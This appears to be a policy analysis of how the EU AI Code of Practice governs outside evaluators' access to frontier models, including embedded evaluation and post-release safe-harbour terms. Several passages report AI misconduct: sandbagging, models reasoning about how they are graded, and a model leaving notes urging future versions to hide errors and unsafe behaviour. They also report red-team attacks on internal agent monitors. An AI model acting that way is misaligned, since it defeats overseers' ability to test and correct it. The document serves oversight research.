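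More access, information or time can sometimes make up for having less of the others. For example, access to logits gives precise estimates from fewer samples, which saves time. But an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documentation. And some faults, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, are very hard to find through queries, even with the entire training dataset.

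### Which tests need which access

Black-box access is usually enough to test cyber capabilities, because the evaluator can check the state of a practice network to see whether the model broke in. A helpful-only version of the model is important because refusals would end many attempts early. The evaluator also needs the tools a real attacker would have and enough computing power for long runs.

Appendix 3.2 requires the test to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. If the developer plans to publish the parameters or lets customers fine-tune the model, attackers could fine-tune it, so the evaluator needs to be able to as well.

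Biology tests need similar access but more time from human experts, who have to judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. They also benefit from knowing which hazardous topics the developer removed from the training data. To test for harmful manipulation, an evaluator may need to recruit people and measure whether the model changes their beliefs, in which case time and money are likely to matter more than access to activations.

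Testing for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, requires deeper access. A model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it, so queries alone are a poor way to tell them apart. The easiest check is to read the chain of thought. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model on a few solved examples. If its score then rises sharply, it probably had the ability already, although with longer training it may simply have learned it. Evaluators can also use probes on the model's activations, but this requires grey-box or white-box access.

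Sandbagging is most closely connected with loss of control, but it would also make cyber or biology results unreliable. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Appendix 3.2 requires every evaluation to minimise the risk of deception. A cyber evaluator that sees signs of sandbagging should therefore be able to ask for deeper access partway through the evaluation.

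To test safeguards, evaluators need the version of the model that customers will use, with its filters on, because they cannot judge the safeguards from a helpful-only version. Ideally, they should also see how each filter responds to each prompt, so they can tell which layer of protection stopped a request. Evaluators who have only the customer version may underestimate the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes its members' risk assessments as having two stages, one for capabilities and one for mitigations.

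### What "adequate" leaves to the signatory

The chapter's glossary does not define "adequate", so the signatory initially decides what it means. But Appendix 3.4 requires access to be adequate "to conduct the model evaluations pursuant to this Appendix 3", and those evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's abilities. An interface that allows a few dozen queries a day would not be enough for a serious cyber test.

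Signatories must provide activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought only "as appropriate", so they may withhold any that would not help assess the risk in question. The same sentence later lists the model version with the fewest mitigations, and it is unclear whether "as appropriate" applies to that too. It probably does not, because Measure 3.5 gives evaluators this version after release without that qualification, and it would be odd to give them less access for the tests that inform the release decision. Signatories must provide a helpful-only version only "if it exists", and otherwise the available version with the fewest mitigations.

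The glossary defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. Best practice means what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risk. If every developer gave evaluators one week, a company could claim that one week was best practice, but the claim would be weak because providers would have to accept a week as the best method, not just a convenient one. The chapter's first recital adds that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. The AI Office can also ask a signatory to justify its choice of standard.

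### Attempts to set minimum levels

Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn these words into minimum levels. They match a package of access to each of the three standards:

- **Access Level 1 (best practice):** black-box access with helpful-only versions and chains of thought, basic information about the model and at least 20 business days. They consider this the minimum under the Code, suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
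- **Access Level 2 (state of the art):** fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses and a detailed account of the internal evaluations. It is meant for models with significant gains in capability.
- **Access Level 3 (beyond the state of the art):** white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. It is meant for large jumps in capability or cases where the release decision depends on the result.

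Level 1 access will often be too low for the evaluations the Code requires. A minor update or low-risk model may well count as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model, and so need no outside evaluation. The duty to get outside evaluation therefore applies mainly to models that have become more capable. For these, Charnock and colleagues recommend Level 2, which they consider "clearly within reach" for today's developers.

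The levels are less helpful on time. According to the text, Level 1 evaluators have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but the accompanying table lists at least 20 business days for both Level 1 and Level 2. That figure comes from the Code rather than from company practice. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information and acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently.

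The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is more flexible. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). This wording suits many kinds of tests, but "sufficient" is as open to dispute as "adequate".

The Commission has proposed much deeper access for evaluations it runs itself. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the proposal, the April 2026 draft rules covered model parameters, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a provider gives its own employees. Private evaluators could not rely on those rules, but the draft suggests that the Commission doubts whether a remote interface is enough to detect every systemic risk, and this doubt could influence how the AI Office interprets "adequate".

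### Evidence that access changes the result

The clearest example is a biology evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares two versions of the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. One version represented the planned release and the other was helpful-only. OpenAI had switched off its external biology filters for the assessment, so the main difference between the versions was whether the model itself had learned to refuse.

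In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The release candidate refused. The helpful-only version set a new high score and evaded one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. The method was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice, so the result does not show that the model made an attack easy. But an evaluator with only the release candidate would have learned only that the model refused the task.

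That ability still matters even if the finished product refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards after the limited release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. Some dangerous requests were therefore likely to get through.

Trained refusals limited SecureBio's earlier assessment of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had again switched off the external filters, but the model refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the rest. The model also partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at the DNA-screening task. Two of the three experts who questioned it by hand couldn't establish the full extent of its knowledge in their fields.

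Refusals can also change how models rank. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, Opus 4 would score below 10% and look far less capable. If they are left out, it ranks higher, but on a small and possibly easier set of questions. Testing a helpful-only version of Opus 4 would have largely avoided this problem.

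More resources do not always change the result of an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model work with tools. Although this is unsurprising for a test of knowledge, it shows why the access evaluators receive should depend on the question they are trying to answer.

The evidence on hidden reasoning is more indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. An evaluator who saw only the answers could not observe this. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. It monitors the chains of thought of Astra and similar models internally, so it evidently considers them useful evidence. None of this measures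 how often seeing the reasoning would change an evaluator's conclusion.

Most of the research on fine-tuning and white-box access uses models that anyone can download. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone were an unreliable way to find hidden triggers or ways around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, a group that includes Casper, say later studies reached similar conclusions by changing models' internals. But as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model. The case for helpful-only versions is therefore stronger than the case for giving every evaluator gradients and activations.

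### A calendar for one evaluation

Appendix 3.4 requires enough time to design or adapt a test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. The benchmark of at least 20 business days covers most cases. An evaluator may need less time to rerun a finished automated test, and more if it has to develop a new method.

If the company first holds a public call of 20 business days, the call and the testing take eight weeks. Contracts, security checks and the write-up take additional time, which the Code does not specify. The calendar below allows two weeks before testing and two weeks after it. It ignores public holidays and counts back from 3 September 2026, when OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

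| Stage | Business days | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for evaluators | 20 | 11 June to 8 July |
| Selection, contract and security checks | 10 | 9 to 22 July |
| Testing | 20 | 23 July to 19 August |
| Write-up and release decision | 10 | 20 August to 2 September |

The whole process takes twelve weeks. OpenAI had released its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only ten weeks earlier, on 26 June. On this schedule, it would have had to advertise for Astra's evaluators about two weeks before it released Sol.

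Signatories can avoid most of this difficulty by contracting qualified evaluators in advance, so that they don't need a public call for each model. Without the call and the contract stage, the process takes only six weeks, which fits between two releases ten weeks apart.

The developer must still have a testable model six weeks before launch, but it may keep changing that model until the last few days. With an early checkpoint, evaluators could design and debug their tests, then repeat the most important ones on the release candidate. This is practical, since SecureBio received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and several of GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the final version differs greatly from the early checkpoint, two or three days of repeat tests may not be enough.

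The timing of an evaluation matters as well as its length. A company has little chance to act on the findings of a twenty-day evaluation that ends the night before a launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators with employee-like access, treats timing and length as separate choices that the developer and the evaluator should agree on before starting.

### What goes wrong when time is short

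Evaluators often get much less than 20 days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they commonly receive only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and had also reduced the scope of its assessment.

Evaluators with little time tend to rely on tests they already have. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't build new tests for the model or rerun failed ones. A run might fail because of a broken tool or a bad prompt, and an evaluator without time to investigate may record the failure as a lack of ability in the model.

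Short deadlines probably harm expert work more than automated tests. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April. It still ran each of its standard knowledge tests at least ten times, with margins of error well under one percentage point. But its experts talked with the model for only about 22 hours in total, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards. It did not blame these limits on the schedule, and more time would not have removed the model's refusals. Even so, a precise score on a standard test can make a short evaluation look more thorough than it was.

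A careful reader can often spot a rushed evaluation. The access dates are the best clue, if the report gives them. Other clues are a narrow scope, very few repeats, results from an early checkpoint, and a statement that the evaluators did not test the safeguards against determined users. "We found no evidence of a dangerous capability" is much less reassuring after four days of access than after twenty, especially if the model refused many of the tasks.

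Evaluators who cannot get more time should first ask what result would change the release decision, then start with light tests, look more closely where those find a signal, and state the limitations in the report. This advice comes from France's AI evaluation institute, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The approach makes good use of a short period, but it can miss an ability that appears only after extensive work on prompts and tools.

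Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation. A company that gives its outside evaluators four days should therefore widen that margin, and if the model is already close to the company's risk limit, it should give them more time before release. The Code does not expressly require a signatory to treat a rushed outside evaluation as if none had taken place.

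## Placing evaluators inside the company

An evaluator that gets four days with a finished model has little chance to learn how the company trained it or uses it internally. Embedded evaluation is meant to give outsiders the time and access to learn this. The European Commission defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period so they can assess systemic risks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements that use the term, and the AI Office is now considering what such arrangements should look like.

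### What an insider can see

A pre-release evaluation measures what one model does in a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure such results reveal much beyond the test's settings. An embedded evaluator can also examine what happened when the company gave the model real work. Logs show which commands an AI agent ran and whether the monitoring system detected a forbidden one. Incident records show how often things went wrong and how staff responded.

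Evaluators inside the company can also examine models that it never releases, which the pre-release evaluation duty does not cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, starts from this problem and mainly argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, while most outside tests have taken place before release and through an external interface.

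Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), argues that testing a model's final version will not be enough to detect it. Apollo wants outsiders to study earlier checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI has published an example of such a sign. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a developer trains against such behaviour, the model may stop or may learn to hide it better, and an evaluator who can see only the final model will struggle to tell which.

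A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises, published in March and October 2026 respectively, found new vulnerabilities. They are good evidence for giving evaluators access to internal systems, but because three weeks was enough to find vulnerabilities, they are weaker evidence for placing evaluators inside the company permanently.

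### Where the proposals differ

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026. More than 100 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides its rules on independence, the letter calls for:

- several evaluation organisations at each company, free to report where they disagree with each other or with the staff;
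- the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties;
- private conversations with relevant staff and direct communication with the board;
- publication of findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions for specific reasons such as security and intellectual property;
- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.

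GovAI's white paper recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Assessment should be continuous, evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and there should be a clear route for escalating concerns. Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, two of the paper's authors, were vice-chairs for the Code's safety chapter. Their involvement suggests that some of the Code's drafters see a need for more than it now requires, though it doesn't make the paper an interpretation of the Code.

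Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* followed on 30 September. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), a page that also lists later posts, the principles centre on "claim-based", publicly reported assessments. In such an assessment, the evaluator checks a specific claim about safety, for example that the company's monitors would detect a model trying to disable them. This gives readers a clearer answer than a general review would, but the evaluator may overlook a danger that no claim covers. Apollo partly addressed this the next day in a post setting out four claims that every safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) must make about scheming.

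The Forum's letter has the widest scope, covering models, serious incidents and the company's training, deployment and oversight practices. It sets no reporting schedule, so GovAI's quarterly reports would complement it well. The letter also describes embedding evaluators as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, so signatories could not use embedding as a reason to neglect their duty to provide access after release.

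### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, as CNBC reported. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord on outside auditing.

Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

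The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to what the Forum wants. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

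Excluding model architecture goes beyond the exceptions in the Forum's letter, unless Anthropic's own risk teams also lack access to it. The publication terms are still strong, especially given that Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier for its current review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, though it can still reach its own conclusions.

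METR published reviews of two other sections of that risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews don't yet show what embedding adds, because METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's earlier risk reports without being embedded there.

### OpenAI's narrower assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commentator Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

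| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
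| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

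Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has no log to prove it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account. Employees may also hesitate to speak, because two people OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over their contacts with evaluators.

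OpenAI did agree not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will see training data, rewards and available reasoning traces, and can query intermediate checkpoints. This is much more access than evaluators usually get before a release.

Time may be the more serious limit. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for only six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or made mistakes. Six weeks or four months should allow more human checking, but a team of six could still have more logs than it can read.

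### The AI Office's workshop and Hungary's proposal

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Applicants must submit proposals, which the Office will use to select participants and prepare a discussion document. It particularly wants to hear from people who have conducted embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon or have published proposals.

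Many of the Office's questions concern problems that have already come up at Anthropic and OpenAI. It asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, deployment logs and incident records, how long they should stay, and how to settle disputes when they want to widen the scope. It also asks whether evaluators should be allowed to disclose what access a company refused them, on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and how long a delay might last. Another question is whether the report should indicate if a redaction affects its conclusions.

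The questions on qualifications build on the Office's July workshop about external evaluators. Much embedded work is confidential, so an experienced evaluator may have few publications. The Office asks how it could take confidential work into account. It also asks whether there should be public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators and whether a regulator should assign evaluators to them.

Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). If the teams worked for a public authority, the companies would no longer choose or pay their own examiners. Staffing would be difficult. Seven signatories probably have systemic-risk models, and giving each a team of six, like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, would take 42 people. The AI Office's entire AI safety team had fewer people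 than that in July.

Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because providers still define much of what counts as safe. She cites OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when measuring GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, which risks overestimating the model in order to avoid underestimating it. An EU team inside the company could see such choices being made, but would need its own standards to challenge them.

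### Whether the Code already requires it

Appendix 3.5 requires model evaluations by outsiders but does not entitle them to an office, incident files or interviews about how the company manages its agents. A signatory that gives qualified evaluators adequate access for 20 business days can therefore comply without embedding anyone.

The best argument for a broader duty is the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models that recognise a test can undermine the assessments required by the AI Act, and points to the Code's provisions on sandbagging and safety margins. If researchers came to agree that they could assess loss of control properly only with training records and internal logs, the AI Office could treat both as part of "adequate access" for that risk. The Commission already describes the January workshop as an exchange on the state of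 the art in embedded evaluation. The Forum's letter links to statements of support for the idea from the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which account for five of the seven signatories probably subject to the chapter.

But this argument covers only material that evaluators need to test a model. Appendix 3.4 already includes training data and past results, so adding earlier checkpoints would be a modest extension. Reviewing whether employees follow the company's safety policy is not a model evaluation, even if such reviews become common. A higher standard for evaluations also would not extend the duty to models kept internal.

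The practice is also too new to be a clear standard. Only two companies have signed agreements, on very different terms. The AI Office could reasonably ask a signatory why its evaluators did not need deeper access, but it would struggle to show that the lack of an embedded team breached the Code. If the Office wants to require embedding, it should propose this when it reviews the Code.

An embedded team could carry out some of the tests the Code requires. It would already know the company's systems, which would help when releases are only weeks apart. But OpenAI's four assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they would not replace outside tests for biology, cyber offence or harmful manipulation.

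### The risk of depending on the host

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems as the staff do. The usual pressures on evaluators, such as the fear of losing access, are also likely to be stronger there. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of supervisors who work inside large banks, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's invitation, while METR needs Anthropic's agreement to be there.

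Outside funding helps evaluators stay independent. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for instance by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Anthropic's payments to Accenture are hard to reconcile with that condition.

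The AI Office suggests two further safeguards for discussion: rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Rotation limits how close evaluators get to the company's staff, but each newcomer needs time to learn its systems. A team of six could replace two people every six months, so that nobody stayed longer than eighteen months and most of the team always had experience.

A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining the company immediately after assessing it. It would make evaluators harder to recruit, since the field is small and many qualified people could earn much more at an AI company. A year's wait, perhaps with some pay, seems a reasonable condition for access to a company's most sensitive records.

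Neither safeguard prevents an organisation from protecting its relationship with the host. The Forum's proposal for several evaluators at each company is more useful for that, because one team's omissions are easier to spot when its report can be compared with another's. The company should also use different organisations to advise on a model and to judge it. Goodfire is to help OpenAI debug its training and improve alignment, so Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later whether the resulting model is safe to release.

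## Access and protection from retaliation after release

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators themselves and negotiated separate terms with each. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires a more open process once a model is on the market. A signatory must publish selection criteria, consider applications and give the evaluators it selects free access to the model. It also promises not to retaliate against them for what they test or publish if they meet five conditions.

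Outside evaluators' access after release is part of post-market monitoring, in which a signatory looks for signs that a risk it accepted at release is no longer acceptable or that its Model Report is out of date. The Code gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and public leaderboards, which a signatory must take into account but need not all use. Access for outside evaluators is compulsory unless the model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, so a signatory cannot offer a bug bounty instead.

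### The three kinds of access

For each systemic risk, evaluators must be able to use:

- the most capable version of the model on the market with regard to that risk;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version, and its chains of thought, if available.

The most capable version of a model may differ by risk. If a company sells a general model and a version with extra training in programming, cyber evaluators probably need the programming version, while evaluators of harmful manipulation may need the general one.

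"If available" more plausibly excludes models that produce no chains of thought than chains of thought that companies hide from customers. If evaluators could see only the reasoning that customers already see, the second item would add almost nothing to the first. One of the eleven monitoring examples also supports this reading, because it involves signatories themselves monitoring hidden chains of thought that third parties cannot see. The phrase could still cause disputes, since many companies hide chains of thought from customers and might argue that hidden reasoning is unavailable.

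The third kind of access, to a helpful-only version of the model, is the most valuable to researchers because the company may never have sold that version. Publishing a model's parameters counts as a form of access under Measure 3.5, so anyone who downloads the model already has the first kind and usually the second. A company that publishes parameters but keeps a helpful-only version to itself must still let evaluators use that version.

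The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures may differ for each kind of access. For instance, a company might give 100 researchers free accounts for the released model, show the chains of thought to 30 of them and let five test the helpful-only version in its offices. A competitor could use the chains of thought to train its own model, so the company has a reason to keep the second group smaller, and it has a stronger reason to limit the third. But it must give each kind of access to an "adequate number" of evaluators, so none of the groups can be empty.

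The Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators. Two for each risk seems a sensible minimum, because each can check the other's results. A widely used model with many possible dangers would need more.

"Free" most naturally means free of charge, which matters because testing an AI agent can be expensive. A cyber test with 200 tasks, each repeated ten times at €3 per attempt, would cost €6,000, so €500 of free credit would not be enough. For evaluators who have to work on the company's premises, Samwald and colleagues add "including transport", which suggests that the company should also arrange or pay for their travel.

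Measure 3.5 sets no deadline for access to begin and no minimum period for it. A company could open applications three months after launching a model and take another two months to answer them, by which time it might be about to replace the model. Access that late would hardly help the company monitor the model, so it would be difficult to call adequate, but a fixed deadline would be much easier to apply than a test of adequacy.

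### Published criteria for choosing evaluators

Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". This lets researchers see in advance whether they might qualify, and lets outsiders judge whether a company is excluding its critics. However, companies don't have to publish the number of places or the names of those they accept, or give reasons to those they turn down.

The criteria for evaluators can be less demanding after release than before it. Appendix 3.5 requires "qualified" evaluators with significant expertise and experience, while Measure 3.5 requires only that they be independent and external. A doctoral student with a good idea and no publications could therefore be eligible. This makes sense because the release decision does not depend on the student's work, and a wider group may find problems that specialists overlook.

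Suitable criteria might cover the research question, the applicant's ability to carry out the project, any ties to the company and, for the helpful-only version, security. A company could reasonably ask for more experience from someone who wants to question an unrestricted model about pathogens. It should not require applicants to work on its own research priorities, because that would exclude researchers who study questions the company has not examined. It also should not require them to submit their conclusions for approval, because that would conflict with the Code's definition of independence.

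A limited search found no criteria from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they or other signatories may have published some.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitoring in more general terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring as one source for its risk assessments. Anthropic says that it updates its usage policy and detection methods in response to how people use its models, and that outsiders can report potential security vulnerabilities in several ways. These channels are useful, but an outsider needs access to a helpful-only version of a model before they can report a fault in it.

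A METR (2025) document, apparently a template for developers to adapt, includes a section called "Independent external evaluators" under post-market monitoring. So at least one evaluator expected companies to cover external evaluators in their Frameworks.

The AI Office may know more than the public does. According to Mondaq, its formal requests to providers in August 2026 also covered the monitoring of models on the market. If a signatory had not published any criteria, those requests were an early chance for the Office to ask why.

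### How signatories may use the results

After release, a signatory may access, store and analyse evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. The rule is stricter before release, when the signatory needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse anything from their test runs. The difference is reasonable, because a company that learns of a dangerous fault in a model with millions of users should be able to investigate it immediately.

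The company cannot use the evaluator's prompts or results for other purposes. For example, it cannot advertise a good score that it knows only from reading the results, or study the prompts for product ideas. If the evaluator publishes the score, the company can presumably cite it like anyone else.

The company also may not train its models on the inputs or outputs of the tests without the evaluators' express permission, even when the training would make the model safer. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, the company can study the prompt and block it with a filter, but it needs permission to train on it. Most researchers would probably agree, since they want the fault fixed. They have good reason to refuse if the company asks to train on a whole set of test questions, because that would spoil the test.

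A company could try to avoid the rule by having its staff or another model rewrite the questions and training on the new versions. The ban's literal wording covers only the original inputs and outputs, but close paraphrases would spoil the test in much the same way, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Filters are another borderline case because many are themselves small AI models. The ban probably does not cover them, since "their models" in the chapter normally means the general-purpose models it regulates, but a careful company would still ask.

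All of this requires companies to keep evaluators' traffic separate from ordinary customers' traffic. A company that routinely trains on customer conversations could break the rule by accidentally training on evaluators' conversations too, unless it marks their accounts.

### The promise not to retaliate and its conditions

Signatories promise not to undertake "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. Legal retaliation would include suing a researcher for breaching the terms of service, and probably threatening to sue. Technical retaliation would include closing the researcher's account or slowing it until the test became impossible.

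The promise depends on five conditions. The examples in the table are invented.

| The evaluator must | Keeps the protection | Loses the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless expressly permitted | A faulty script floods the service with requests, and the researcher stops it on noticing | The researcher overloads the service on purpose to see whether the filters fail, without asking first |
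| Not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and handle any such data with care | The model reveals a customer's address; the researcher records only what the report needs, shares it with nobody else and deletes it as soon as the law allows | The researcher repeats the trick to collect thousands of addresses |
| Not intentionally use the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security | The researcher asks for instructions to make a toxin and has a chemist check them on paper | The researcher follows the instructions and makes the toxin |
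| Not use the findings to threaten anyone | The researcher tells the company that publication will follow on the date they agreed in advance | The researcher demands €50,000 to keep quiet |
| Follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities | The researcher reports a way around the safeguards and waits for the period in the procedure | The researcher posts it online the same day |

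The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions protects researchers who make honest mistakes. If a model under test broke into a real computer system, as happened in several cyber evaluations in 2026, the evaluator would keep the protection unless they had intended the break-in. The system's owner could still sue, because the promise binds only the signatory. It does not bind third parties, including public prosecutors and the company that hosts the researcher's data.

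The third condition is the easiest for a company to abuse. Evaluators test a model for dangerous knowledge by asking it for that knowledge, and a company could describe this as a risk to public safety in itself. That reading would defeat the purpose of the access. The condition makes more sense if it concerns what evaluators do with the answers, including how securely they store them.

Companies could also retaliate in ways that are neither legal nor technical, such as rejecting the researcher's next application, persuading a funder to withdraw a grant or criticising the researcher in public. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter on embedded evaluators would prohibit retaliation through the loss of funding, but Measure 3.5 does not mention this form of retaliation. A rejected application is harder to classify, because refusing to renew an account has the same effect as closing it, which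 is technical retaliation. Published access criteria help because a researcher who met them the previous year can ask what has changed.

Evaluators are more likely to lose access through automatic enforcement than through deliberate retaliation. Many developers have systems that suspend accounts after repeated requests about weapons or hacking, and a safety evaluator may send many such requests. A suspension ends the test even if the company did not mean to retaliate. The company should exempt evaluators' accounts in advance and have a person review any suspension quickly.

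If a researcher breaks a condition, the only effect is that the company may respond as it would to any other user. The breach does not make the researcher's conduct illegal. It is harder to say whether an evaluator could enforce the promise against a company that broke it.

### Earlier calls for a safe harbour

Researchers had asked for similar protection before the Code existed. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI models in good faith, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. They were concerned that companies' terms of service prohibited many methods that safety research requires, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. The legal part of the proposal would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect them from account suspension.

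Besides protecting external evaluators from retaliation, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give them free access, including to model versions that customers can't buy. Its conditions resemble the rules under which software companies have long accepted reports from security researchers.

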